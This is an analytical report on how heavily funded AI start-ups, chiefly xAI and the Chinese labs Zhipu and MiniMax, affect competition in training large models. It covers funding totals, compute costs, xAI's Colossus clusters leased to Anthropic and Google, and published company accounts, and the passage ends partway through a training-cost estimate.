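# How Well-Funded Newcomers Affect Competition in Training Large AI Models

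## What large-model training requires and who has entered

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running the network on vast amounts of text, code, images or simulated experience and correcting its errors. Through 2026, three established laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, led the capability rankings. Since 2023, and much faster since 2024, investors have given new companies anywhere from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of dollars to compete with them.

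These newcomers are companies founded or newly funded since 2023 to train large general models or their intended successors. Some use established training methods at large scale. Others are what the press calls "neolabs", which put long-term research and new models ahead of immediate profit, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. More companies with more money do not necessarily mean faster progress, because chips, electricity and experienced researchers are all limited in the short run. A company that rents ten thousand chips may have outbid someone else for them.

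### What a company needs

In AI, "compute" means computing work or the capacity to do it. People measure it in operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), chips, megawatts or dollars, and converting between these units always requires assumptions. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days, and renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost a little over $8 million.

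Those are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the largest models need far more. The sum is also small beside a billion-dollar funding round, and much of the difference arises because the calculation covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Development compute is all the computing a company uses to make models, including the final run, earlier experiments, failed runs, and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by other models). Running models for customers, called inference, requires additional compute. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that tracks and funds such companies, estimates that compute for training and inference together typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending.

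A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A model can be at the frontier when it is released and fall behind a few months later as better models appear, so a newcomer has to plan for how capable its rivals' models will be when its own is finished.

Companies can buy chips, which is a capital expenditure (money spent on lasting assets), or rent them from a cloud company. Either way, someone has to supply the electricity, and new generating capacity can take up to eight years to come online in some regions, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarized in Kotite and Rosenberg's *The Rise of NeoLabs*. In June 2026, Radical Ventures called guaranteed, multi-year access to compute the real constraint, ahead of capital. But in early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news digest, relayed a report from The Information that chip rental rates were falling.

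Training large models also requires researchers, though a company needs few of them. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company, which Dean co-founded, had 43 people when it announced its $1.2 billion first round. That is about $28 million per person. Keeping researchers is expensive, and Radical Ventures warns that a struggling lab may lose staff to established companies that offer ten times the pay.

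Training a large model also requires data. Companies collect it from the web, license it, pay people to write and grade answers, or generate it with simulators and other models. One cheap shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some newcomers hope to need much less data. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that raised $1 billion in 2026, is looking for ways to train models with less data and compute, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

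Finally, a newcomer needs enough money to survive years without profit. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years after its founding, and in those years it and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion, by Radical Ventures' count. Investors accept the wait because the potential return is so large. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* estimates how large, using twelve laboratories that have almost no product or revenue and a combined valuation of about $127 billion. Early-stage investors aim for a tenfold return, so if most of the companies return nothing, the one winner has to be worth about $1.3 trillion.

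Like neolabs, biotechnology firms run for years on investors' money, but each phase of a clinical trial gives their investors a result they can use to revalue the company. Between a neolab's funding rounds, there are only scattered outside signals of progress, according to a study by the venture firm Leonis Capital that appears in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The size of the last round is often the most prominent number available to outsiders.

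### The waves of entry

| Date | Entrant | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | xAI (United States) | Elon Musk founds a laboratory to compete directly with OpenAI and Google. |
| 2023 | Mistral (France) | Former DeepMind and Meta researchers start a maker of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. |
| 2023 | Chinese start-ups | Moonshot AI and DeepSeek start up, while investors put new money into the older Zhipu and MiniMax. |
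| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announces the company and raises $1 billion within four months. |
| 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raises $2 billion before releasing a product. |
| October 2025 | Reflection AI | The company, which dates from 2024, raises $2 billion to build an open-weight model. |
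| March 2026 | AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, raises about $1 billion for models that learn about the physical world. |
| April 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver raises a $1.1 billion first round in London. |
| December 2026 | Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three former Google colleagues close their $1.2 billion first round. |

First rounds of this size were new. Ineffable's was the largest seed financing Europe had seen, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. Investors are also funding companies sooner. 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) counted at least nine AI companies that passed a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026, four of them Chinese. Most of the nine had no product and no revenue, and not all of them train general models; one makes robot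 hands.

The previous cohort suggests that staying in the field is much harder than entering it. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) re-examined the 14 start-ups that led the field in early 2024, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By February 2026, nine of the 14 had stalled, judging by the growth of their valuations, which S&P Global admits is a crude measure. Of the ten that had raised the most, three had gone bankrupt, lost their core staff to a larger company or otherwise shrunk to a shell.

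### How much money, and how much of it is real

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, which together have raised about $40 billion since 2024. That is about a tenth of the nearly $400 billion raised by the frontier laboratories.

Most of the $40 billion did not go to companies that compete with OpenAI. Radical Ventures sorts model developers into roughly a dozen categories, including biology, media and audio. Neolabs pursuing general intelligence account for $15 billion. This group includes breakaways from the frontier laboratories, developers of world models (which predict how an environment will change) and companies trying other approaches. The $400 billion is about 27 times that $15 billion. The larger figure presumably excludes what Google spends on DeepMind from its own revenue, since that money is not raised in a funding round, and including it would widen the gap.

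Radical Ventures' $15 billion figure for newcomers cannot include xAI, which raised $20 billion in a single round, according to S&P Global. Radical Ventures presumably counts xAI among the frontier laboratories, although the company dates only from 2023. Counting it as a newcomer would shift a large sum from the frontier laboratories' total to the newcomers' total.

Radical Ventures also has a financial interest in neolabs. Its portfolio includes World Labs, Periodic Labs, Ricursive Intelligence and a dozen other model developers, and its report on neolabs ends by inviting founders to get in touch. Six months later it co-led the Discovery Loop round, which Jacobs and Rosenberg announced on the firm's blog in *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*. These interests don't make the count wrong, but a firm that promotes a category to investors has little reason to define it narrowly.

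Other counts differ by a factor of eight. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) brought The Economist's count to a wider public, and Ámbito quotes one by the investment fund VC Cafe.

| Who counted | Companies | Total raised | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC Cafe, in Ámbito | 10 | $11.6 billion | latest large disclosed rounds only |
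| The Economist, in Singh | 29 | $23 billion | neolabs founded over two years |
| Etzioni | 12 | about $30 billion | companies worth over $1 billion without a commercial product |
| Radical Ventures | more than 40 | about $40 billion | researcher-led laboratories, since 2024 |
| Leonis Capital, in 新浪科技 | 119 | $94.3 billion | since 2024, with robotics and AI for science |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions, and a good part of the rest comes from single companies. More than half of Etzioni's $30 billion belongs to Project Prometheus, a company that Jeff Bezos co-founded. The totals also go out of date quickly. Singh cites a $5 billion investment by the chip maker Nvidia in Safe Superintelligence, an amount equal to an eighth of Radical Ventures' figure.

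Even a correct total overstates the cash the companies hold, for two reasons that the Financial Times' Lex column has discussed. Investors may pay in stages, so that a company announces the full sum long before it receives it, and part of a round may consist of compute credits, which the company can spend only on a supplier's machines. Etzioni differs on the first point, saying that biotech investors release money in steps as results come in, while investors in these laboratories provide it in one large round based on a CV. Lex and Etzioni may be describing different deals, or Etzioni may chiefly mean that the founders do not have to pass a scientific test to get the money. Most newcomers are private and publish no accounts, so outsiders usually cannot tell how a round was paid.

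Credits are better documented. S&P Global describes large technology companies that invest billions in AI start-ups, which immediately spend the money on the investors' cloud services. This is one form of supplier financing, in which a chip maker or cloud company funds a laboratory that then buys or rents its chips. Nvidia had invested in nine of Etzioni's twelve companies. Credits are still useful for the question of speed, because compute is most of what these companies buy. They cannot pay salaries, however, so the size of a round heavy in credits overstates a company's cash more than its capacity to train.

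Valuations are an even worse guide. The Chinese start-up 语用科技 (Yuyong Technology) was valued at about $2 billion about three months after its founding, on investments that 虎嗅网 puts at $220 million. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, a law firm's account of current practice, describes funding rounds that close at two prices. A lead investor commits money at a valuation of, say, $200 million, and others join three to eight weeks later at $500 million, so the lead investor can show a paper gain before it has wired all its funds.

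### How a newcomer can change the pace

A newcomer can affect the speed of AI development by adding inputs, taking inputs from others, or changing how hard others work.

Suppose a newcomer uses an amount of compute C, and a share d of it would otherwise have gone to other developers. The net addition to the field is (1 − d)C. If the newcomer's order leads someone to build a data centre that nobody would have built otherwise, d is close to zero. If the newcomer rents machines that a rival was about to rent, d is close to one. The same calculation applies to researchers, for whom d is probably high in the short run because nobody can train an experienced researcher in a year. Radical Ventures, an investor, similarly says that the path to the frontier gets harder as more competitors need compute and talent.

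Newcomers can affect the training of large models even if they only get chips that other companies would have used. Ten companies with a thousand chips each cannot carry out a final training run that needs ten thousand at once, so splitting the same stock of chips may slow the development of the largest models. It may also lead to experiments that a single owner would never have tried.

The effect on other companies' effort is harder to observe. Established laboratories might release models sooner, spend more or cut prices because a newcomer threatens them, but they were already racing one another. Radical Ventures mentions Magic and Poolside, two AI coding start-ups that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code overtook. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been responding to the start-ups, but competition with each other would explain the outcome equally well. Whether newcomers intensify competition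 also matters for safety. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first.

Telling the routes apart for a particular company requires knowing how much it raised, what it bought with the money, what it produced, and what its rivals gained or lost. For Discovery Loop, which is four months old, the public answers are incomplete. It raised $1.2 billion at an undisclosed valuation and has hired 43 people. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that they built their own file system and job scheduler in the first days. The amount of compute the company has bought or rented is not public. It says AI agents have improved its models and infrastructure in more than 5,000 automated cycles, and it has shared early results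 with a few companies, but it has announced no product. Google lost four senior researchers to Discovery Loop, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in its funding round.

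## xAI: clusters built for Grok and rented to rivals

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI, which he had co-founded and later left. xAI's Grok models are available inside the social network X, formerly Twitter. No other newcomer has spent as much on chips and data centres, so xAI is the nearest thing to a test of whether a late entrant can reach the frontier by spending heavily. In 2026 it began renting a large part of its capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

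### Who paid

xAI first raised money as other start-ups do. It announced rounds of $6 billion in May 2024 and $6 billion in December 2024, and the $20 billion round that S&P Global records came in January 2026. Meanwhile, Musk was merging his companies. xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Musk controlled all three companies, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as though they had always been one. That is why the public has audited figures for xAI in 2025, and also why those figures come mixed with a social network's.

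The merger gave xAI sources of money that no other newcomer has. The SpaceX segment driven by Starlink, its satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025, according to *S-1/A#2*, SpaceX's second amended prospectus. SpaceX could also borrow. It owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026, and its cash had fallen from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in three months, Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) reports. In June it sold shares to the public, from which it expected to keep about $74.4 billion after costs, and it listed AI compute first among the planned uses.

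### Building Colossus

xAI built its first cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk wrote that year that being faster than any other AI company was the only way to catch up, as News 24's *Elon Musk est en train de gagner la course à l’IA* reported. SpaceX says that it brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days, and the first part of a second cluster, Colossus II, in 91 days. It compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison flatters xAI, because the benchmark is for a project that starts on bare ground and xAI put Colossus inside an existing factory.

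xAI also did not wait for a grid connection. It installed 20 gas turbines, enough to supply about 50,000 homes, without asking for permits, according to News 24. It used a gap in the Clean Air Act to run up to 35 turbines for a year without a permit, and in 2025 regulators allowed it 15 until 2027, as ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, where it says xAI illegally installed and runs 57 turbines. Mississippi's environmental regulator has separately sought about $6.1 million in fines, alleging that xAI began construction at three sites before a storm-water permit covered the work. At the rate Anthropic first agreed to pay for xAI's chips, that is less than four hours' rent. Fines of that size give a company little reason to build more slowly.

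Musk has tended to describe the clusters as larger than they were at the time. When he said in September 2024 that 100,000 chips were operating, News 24 doubted that the site had enough electricity for them. When Colossus II opened in January 2026, he put its capacity at one gigawatt, but satellite images showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts, according to ServerNews.

In September, Epoch AI, an independent research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, ranked Colossus II as the largest operating AI data centre in the world, at about 946 megawatts. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports Epoch's figures for the whole Memphis campus as 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment, 670,000 AI chips and an estimated $48.7 billion of capital. Subtracting Colossus II leaves about 344 megawatts, close to the "more than 300" that Anthropic gives for the original Colossus.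 SpaceX had claimed 1.4 gigawatts by the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). That is close to Epoch's total, though the two figures may not count the same things.

Musk expects Colossus II to hold about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, ServerNews reports. About 420,000 of them are to go into two new sites in Southaven. xAI plans to train models at one, a former training ground for police and firefighters, and run them for users at the other, a former Spam warehouse. Musk's one-gigawatt claim took about eight months to become roughly true, so Colossus II may well reach 1.2 million chips late too.

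### What Grok used

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. This is more than 80 times the compute in the previous section's worked example. At the same assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, 100,000 chips would need about 145 days. A cluster of 200,000 chips could complete five runs of that size in a year. Experiments and inference also need compute, but a single developer has a lot of capacity to fill on a cluster that large.

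xAI did not fill it. It used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to internal documents that the New York Times described in November 2026 and TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* summarises. Several executives suggested renting out the idle machines to recover some of the cost. Musk refused until April 2026, when Anthropic approached him, as IT之家's *马斯克承认 AI 研发落后对手* (2026) recounts from the same investigation.

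Some of the idle capacity may have been hard to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the connections between Colossus and its other data centres. In a large training run, thousands of chips must repeatedly exchange results before any can continue, so a slow link or an older chip holds up the rest. A tenant that uses Colossus as a standalone site does not need the links to xAI's other data centres, and it can give different kinds of chip separate jobs, such as answering users' requests, which need far fewer chips to work in step.

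Either way, xAI had more chips than it could use in 2025, so Grok was probably held back by a shortage of something else, perhaps engineering, methods, data or people.

### The accounts

In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which contains both xAI and X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion, and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion. Advertising on X brought in $1.844 billion of the revenue, according to the newsletter fundaai. That leaves $1.357 billion, less than half of the total, for what SpaceX calls AI solutions and infrastructure. The operating loss also includes X's costs. The newsletter warns against treating 2025 as a normal year, because SpaceX did not yet own xAI and reconstructed the figures afterwards.

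| Period | Revenue of the AI segment | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | $12.73 billion | $4.0 |
| January–March 2026 | $0.82 billion | $7.72 billion | $9.4 |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | $15.8 billion | $6.2 |
| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | $16.44 billion | $2.2 |

The first two rows come from SpaceX's prospectus, the third from Observer's *Elon Musk Projects $1T in SpaceX Revenue After Spending $16B on A.I* (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment's capital expenditure totaled about $53 billion over the 21 months. In each of the last two quarters, it exceeded the $15 billion that Radical Ventures counts for neolabs pursuing general intelligence.

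The AI segment's operating loss shrank from $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $1.26 billion in the second, according to Fortune, and may have disappeared by the third. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter operating income of $2.79 billion for all of SpaceX, including $2.37 billion from the Starlink segment. Rockets and AI together therefore made about $0.4 billion. The rocket segment lost $662 million in the first quarter, and if it was still losing money in the third, the AI segment, by then renamed "Super Intelligence", made an operating profit.

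Most of the AI segment's new revenue came from renting out computing capacity. In the second quarter, cloud agreements contributed $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). In the third quarter, an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). SpaceX's total revenue that quarter was $14.6 billion, so Customer B accounted for about $5 billion, equal to two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

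Advertising brought in another $538 million. The remaining $2 billion or so came from Grok, any other cloud customers and Cursor, an AI coding software company that SpaceX had agreed in June to buy for $60 billion in shares. So Grok's revenue in the quarter was below $2 billion, possibly far below.

### The leases

In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of the original Colossus, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK. The deal soon grew to about 325,000 chips across both clusters. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for them until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months.

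Under the terms in the 20 May prospectus, either company could cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX's amended prospectus specifies that notice could be given only after the first three months. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had asked for the short term and Anthropic had not (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). That fits SpaceX's explanation in the prospectus that it can earn money from spare capacity now and take it back for its own models if it needs to.

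By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had changed the terms. According to Anthropic's prospectus, it will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither side can cancel before dates in January and March 2027, after which the 90 days' notice applies again. The agreements could therefore end in the spring or early summer of 2027 at the earliest. By contrast, Anthropic mostly cannot cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it has to pay even for capacity it does not use.

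Google's lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), either side can give 90 days' notice of termination after 31 December 2026, and Google can accept a proportionately lower fee if SpaceX delivers less capacity than it promised. The New York Times puts the actual payments at about $800 million. Late or incomplete delivery could explain the difference, though nobody has confirmed that. SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI.

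Dividing the fees by the number of chips gives a rough price per chip. Anthropic's original price was about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.30 an hour, and Google's is about $8,360 a month, or $11.50 an hour. Google's chips are probably newer and faster, since Anthropic began with the oldest cluster. Both prices also include more than the chips. The Anthropic agreement, for example, covers other processors, storage and networking. Still, both prices are well above the $2 an hour in the previous section's example, which suggests that the leaders will pay a great deal for large clusters that already work.

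### Rent against spending

At the original prices, the two leases come to $2.17 billion a month, or $26 billion a year. That equals 84 percent of the AI segment's capital expenditure at the first-quarter 2026 rate of $30.9 billion a year. SpaceX then doubled its spending, and the same rent equals about 40 percent of the third-quarter rate of $65.8 billion a year. Anthropic's larger commitment raises the combined rent to $48.2 billion a year, or 73 percent of the third-quarter rate, if Google pays the full contract price and SpaceX delivers everything.

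Tenants are paying for less than 73 percent of construction, because SpaceX first has to cover electricity, repairs, staff and interest out of the rent. But capital expenditure buys machines that can earn rent for several years, and many of those bought in the third quarter were not yet earning any.

Epoch's estimate for the Memphis campus averages about $73,000 of capital per chip. At that average, the 325,000 chips in Anthropic's original agreement cost about $24 billion, and rent of $15 billion a year would cover that in roughly 19 months, excluding running costs. The older chips in the first cluster were probably cheaper, which would shorten the payback period.

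The original terms, however, guaranteed only about six months of rent, covering three initial months and then the notice period. SpaceX risked having to find another tenant, or a use of its own, for machines that were far from paid off. It accepted more of that risk in November when, according to IT之家, it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas.

### Whether the money bought a leading model

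SpaceX describes Grok in its prospectus as one of the world's most advanced frontier models. It cites Grok's four major versions since November 2023 and its results on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts. SpaceX says Grok reached frontier-level scores on this test within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers reported for their models. That speed is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that starts in 2023 can read its rivals' published research and hire people who have already built such models, so it should need less time than they did. Fast progress also doesn't show that Grok was ahead of other models on a given date, and GPQA Diamond is only one test.

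On broader measures, other companies led in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first and second, with 58 and 56 points, on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmark scores that moved to version 4.3 that month. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In August, Bonifacic (2026) ranked xAI fourth, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*.

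People inside SpaceX seem to agree. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), citing the New York Times investigation, reports that Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August, and that Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI division, told staff in November that it was falling behind Anthropic. Musk may have meant the name to goad his engineers, but he had also shared data with them that showed the company trailing its competitors, and he has every reason to present Grok well.

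Yann LeCun of AMI Labs has called xAI a failure. He has an interest in saying so, since AMI Labs is pursuing a different kind of model, but the evidence supports him if xAI's aim was to build the best model. Capital expenditure of about $53 billion in 21 months made xAI one of the leading developers but did not make Grok the best model. xAI's cluster was half-empty in 2025, which suggests that more chips alone would not have helped much. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor also suggests this, because SpaceX says it wants the record of how programmers work with Cursor to improve Grok's training. It evidently thinks good data is part of what Grok lacks.

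Measured by usable compute, xAI did much better. It built two of the largest clusters in the world in under three years, and Anthropic badly needed them. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a shortage of compute would be a significant risk to training and serving its models. By renting Colossus, Anthropic got more than 220,000 working chips without waiting for anyone to build a data centre. How much this sped up its research is unknown, because Anthropic can use the chips to train new models or to serve customers, and no public record shows how it divides them.

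The leaders also began to benefit late. For most of 2025, more than half of Colossus did little useful work, and xAI would not rent it out. If other developers could otherwise have had those chips, xAI's entry may have slowed the field that year, even though its clusters probably helped the leaders in 2026.

Renting to rivals may now be hurting Grok. Musk told engineers that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, and he made some of them justify their chip use every week. SpaceX closed its AI companions project in September and disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in November. These cuts could equally be routine. IT之家 reports that another project, which aimed to train Grok to do office work, had fallen short of Musk's expectations, and SpaceX moved its engineers to Grok's core model and coding. When SpaceX filed its prospectus, it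 was training Grok 5 at Colossus II and said it had enough capacity for both its own models and its tenants.

SpaceX can take back the rented chips in 2027 if Grok needs them, and Anthropic can leave at the same time. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that circulated on X on 11 November, Anthropic would not extend the agreement beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, Infobae reports. A week later he said publicly that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, nearly eight times Epoch's September estimate for the whole Memphis campus. Anthropic has not signed a contract for that capacity.

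## Zhipu and MiniMax: what published accounts show about spending

Two Chinese newcomers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, each had to publish a prospectus setting out its costs before it could list on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange. Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax was due to follow a day later. According to *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an article on both prospectuses in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the two companies are the world's first listed companies whose whole business is AI.

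Zhipu was founded in 2019 and grew out of Tsinghua University. Until 2025 it earned most of its revenue by installing its GLM language models on customers' own computers, and many of those customers were in the public sector. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, sells more to consumers. Its products include Talkie, an app for talking to AI companions, and Hailuo, a video generator.

### Revenue, losses and research

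| Company and period | Revenue | Research and development (R&D) | Loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2023 | $3.5 million | $70 million | $269 million | $89 million |
| MiniMax, 2024 | $31 million | $189 million | $465 million | $244 million |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 million | $253 million | $1,872 million | $251 million |
| MiniMax, January–June 2026 | $117 million | $297 million | $358 million | $293 million |
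| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $221 million | $327 million | $243 million |
| Zhipu, January–June 2026 | $142 million | $317 million | $308 million | $292 million |

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its revenue and losses up to 2025, and CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives its R&D spending for 2025. The latest figures for MiniMax and Zhipu come from their separate reports, each titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Zhipu reports in yuan, and its figures are converted here at 7.2 yuan to the dollar for 2025 and about 6.7 for 2026.

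MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but it never paid out most of that money. Before the listing, its investors held preferred shares that the company could have been required to buy back, and accounting rules treat such shares as debt. When the company's valuation rises, the debt grows, and the company records the increase as a loss. The adjusted loss excludes this increase, share-based pay and listing costs. It is a better measure of how much money the business uses, and in the first half of 2026 it was almost the same at Zhipu and MiniMax.

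Gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, covers very little of either company's research spending. In the first half of 2026, it equalled 12 percent of R&D spending at Zhipu and 7 percent at MiniMax. Zhipu's revenue had grown fivefold in a year, but its gross margin fell from 50 to 26 percent because it now sells mostly access to models in the cloud and has to pay for the computing behind every request. The margin had already begun to fall in 2025, when it slipped to 41 percent on revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million), according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

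Investors therefore cover the rest. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that MiniMax expected to raise about $490 million from its listing and planned to spend around 90 percent of it on R&D. At the company's early 2026 rate of R&D spending, the full $490 million would last about ten months. In July MiniMax raised roughly another $2 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds. It sold the shares at HK$268 each, little more than a third of the HK$752.50 closing price that CnTechPost reported for 2 March. A listing makes it easier to raise more money, but the share price can change a great deal in four months.

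Zhipu raised about $4 billion in the same month, enough for more than six years of R&D at its current rate of spending, so it presumably plans to spend much faster. But that sum is only about a quarter of what SpaceX's AI segment spent on capital projects from July to September. Both Chinese companies also want to sell shares on the mainland to help pay for computing and training, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Asked when MiniMax would make a profit, its founder, Yan Junjie, said the industry's first task was to speed up development.

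### Mostly rented compute

MiniMax's prospectus breaks down its R&D spending by type. In 2022, when the company was small, staff accounted for 52 percent and cloud services for training 39 percent. In 2024 it spent $140.6 million on training compute, or 74 percent of R&D. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent $142.4 million, or 79 percent, and the staff share had fallen to 16 percent. The training compute figure includes experiments with model designs, evaluation and early prototypes as well as the training of finished models, so it is close to what this report calls "development compute". MiniMax spent another $38 million in those nine months on running its models for customers, about a quarter of what it spent on training compute.

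In 2024 MiniMax also spent $87 million on selling and distribution, nearly three times its revenue. It has since cut that sharply, so an even larger share of its spending now goes to research.

Each company's total pay for 2026 sets a minimum for the share of its R&D spending that went to things other than staff. MiniMax paid all its employees, including those outside research, $68.9 million in the first half of the year. Even if all of them had worked on research, $228 million of the $297 million R&D budget, or 77 percent, would have gone to something else. The same calculation for Zhipu also gives 77 percent. Some of that money may have bought data or outside services, but compute is almost certainly the largest part. MiniMax attributes most of the rise in its R&D costs to cloud services for training.

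Both companies rent most of this compute. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, which the company calls a "light-asset" strategy, and that it uses suppliers in China and Singapore. Zhipu bought a lot of computing hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies. Renting lets a newcomer start training without first building a data centre, whereas xAI built its own. It also makes the newcomer dependent on its suppliers' prices and spare capacity, which Zhipu lists among its main risks.

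Zhipu seems to be reserving computing capacity in advance. At the end of June 2026 it had prepaid 1.24 billion yuan for computing and other services, more than ten times the amount six months earlier. It also owed its computing suppliers 1.43 billion yuan, about twice as much as in December. MiniMax may be starting to buy machines. The value of its property and equipment rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in the same six months. The increase would pay for a modest cluster, but it could include other things.

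These accounts are unusually useful because Zhipu and MiniMax rent computing power. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over several years, but a company that rents records the full cost in the period when it uses the machines. Readers can therefore compare an estimate of what the released models cost to train with the total rent for the same period.

### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made this comparison for Epoch AI . They started with each company's development compute spending over a year. They then listed the models it released in a year beginning one quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before the public sees it. For every model they estimated the number of training operations, and they converted that number to dollars:

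cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU is the type of chip used for training. The expression in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. Peak speed is the chip's maximum, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips run below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Denain and Wu assumed that all but one of the models were trained on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For ordinary training, they assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

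Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, is too recent for their sample, but Zhipu has published enough about it for a rough estimate. The model has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion of them for any one token, and these are the ones that count for compute. Zhipu describes the training data as "30T-scale", which presumably means about 30 trillion tokens. With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

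1. Training takes 6 × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ = 3.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. At 25 percent utilisation, one chip completes 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour.
3. The run therefore needs about 3.6 million GPU-hours.
4. At $2.25 an hour, it costs about $8.2 million.

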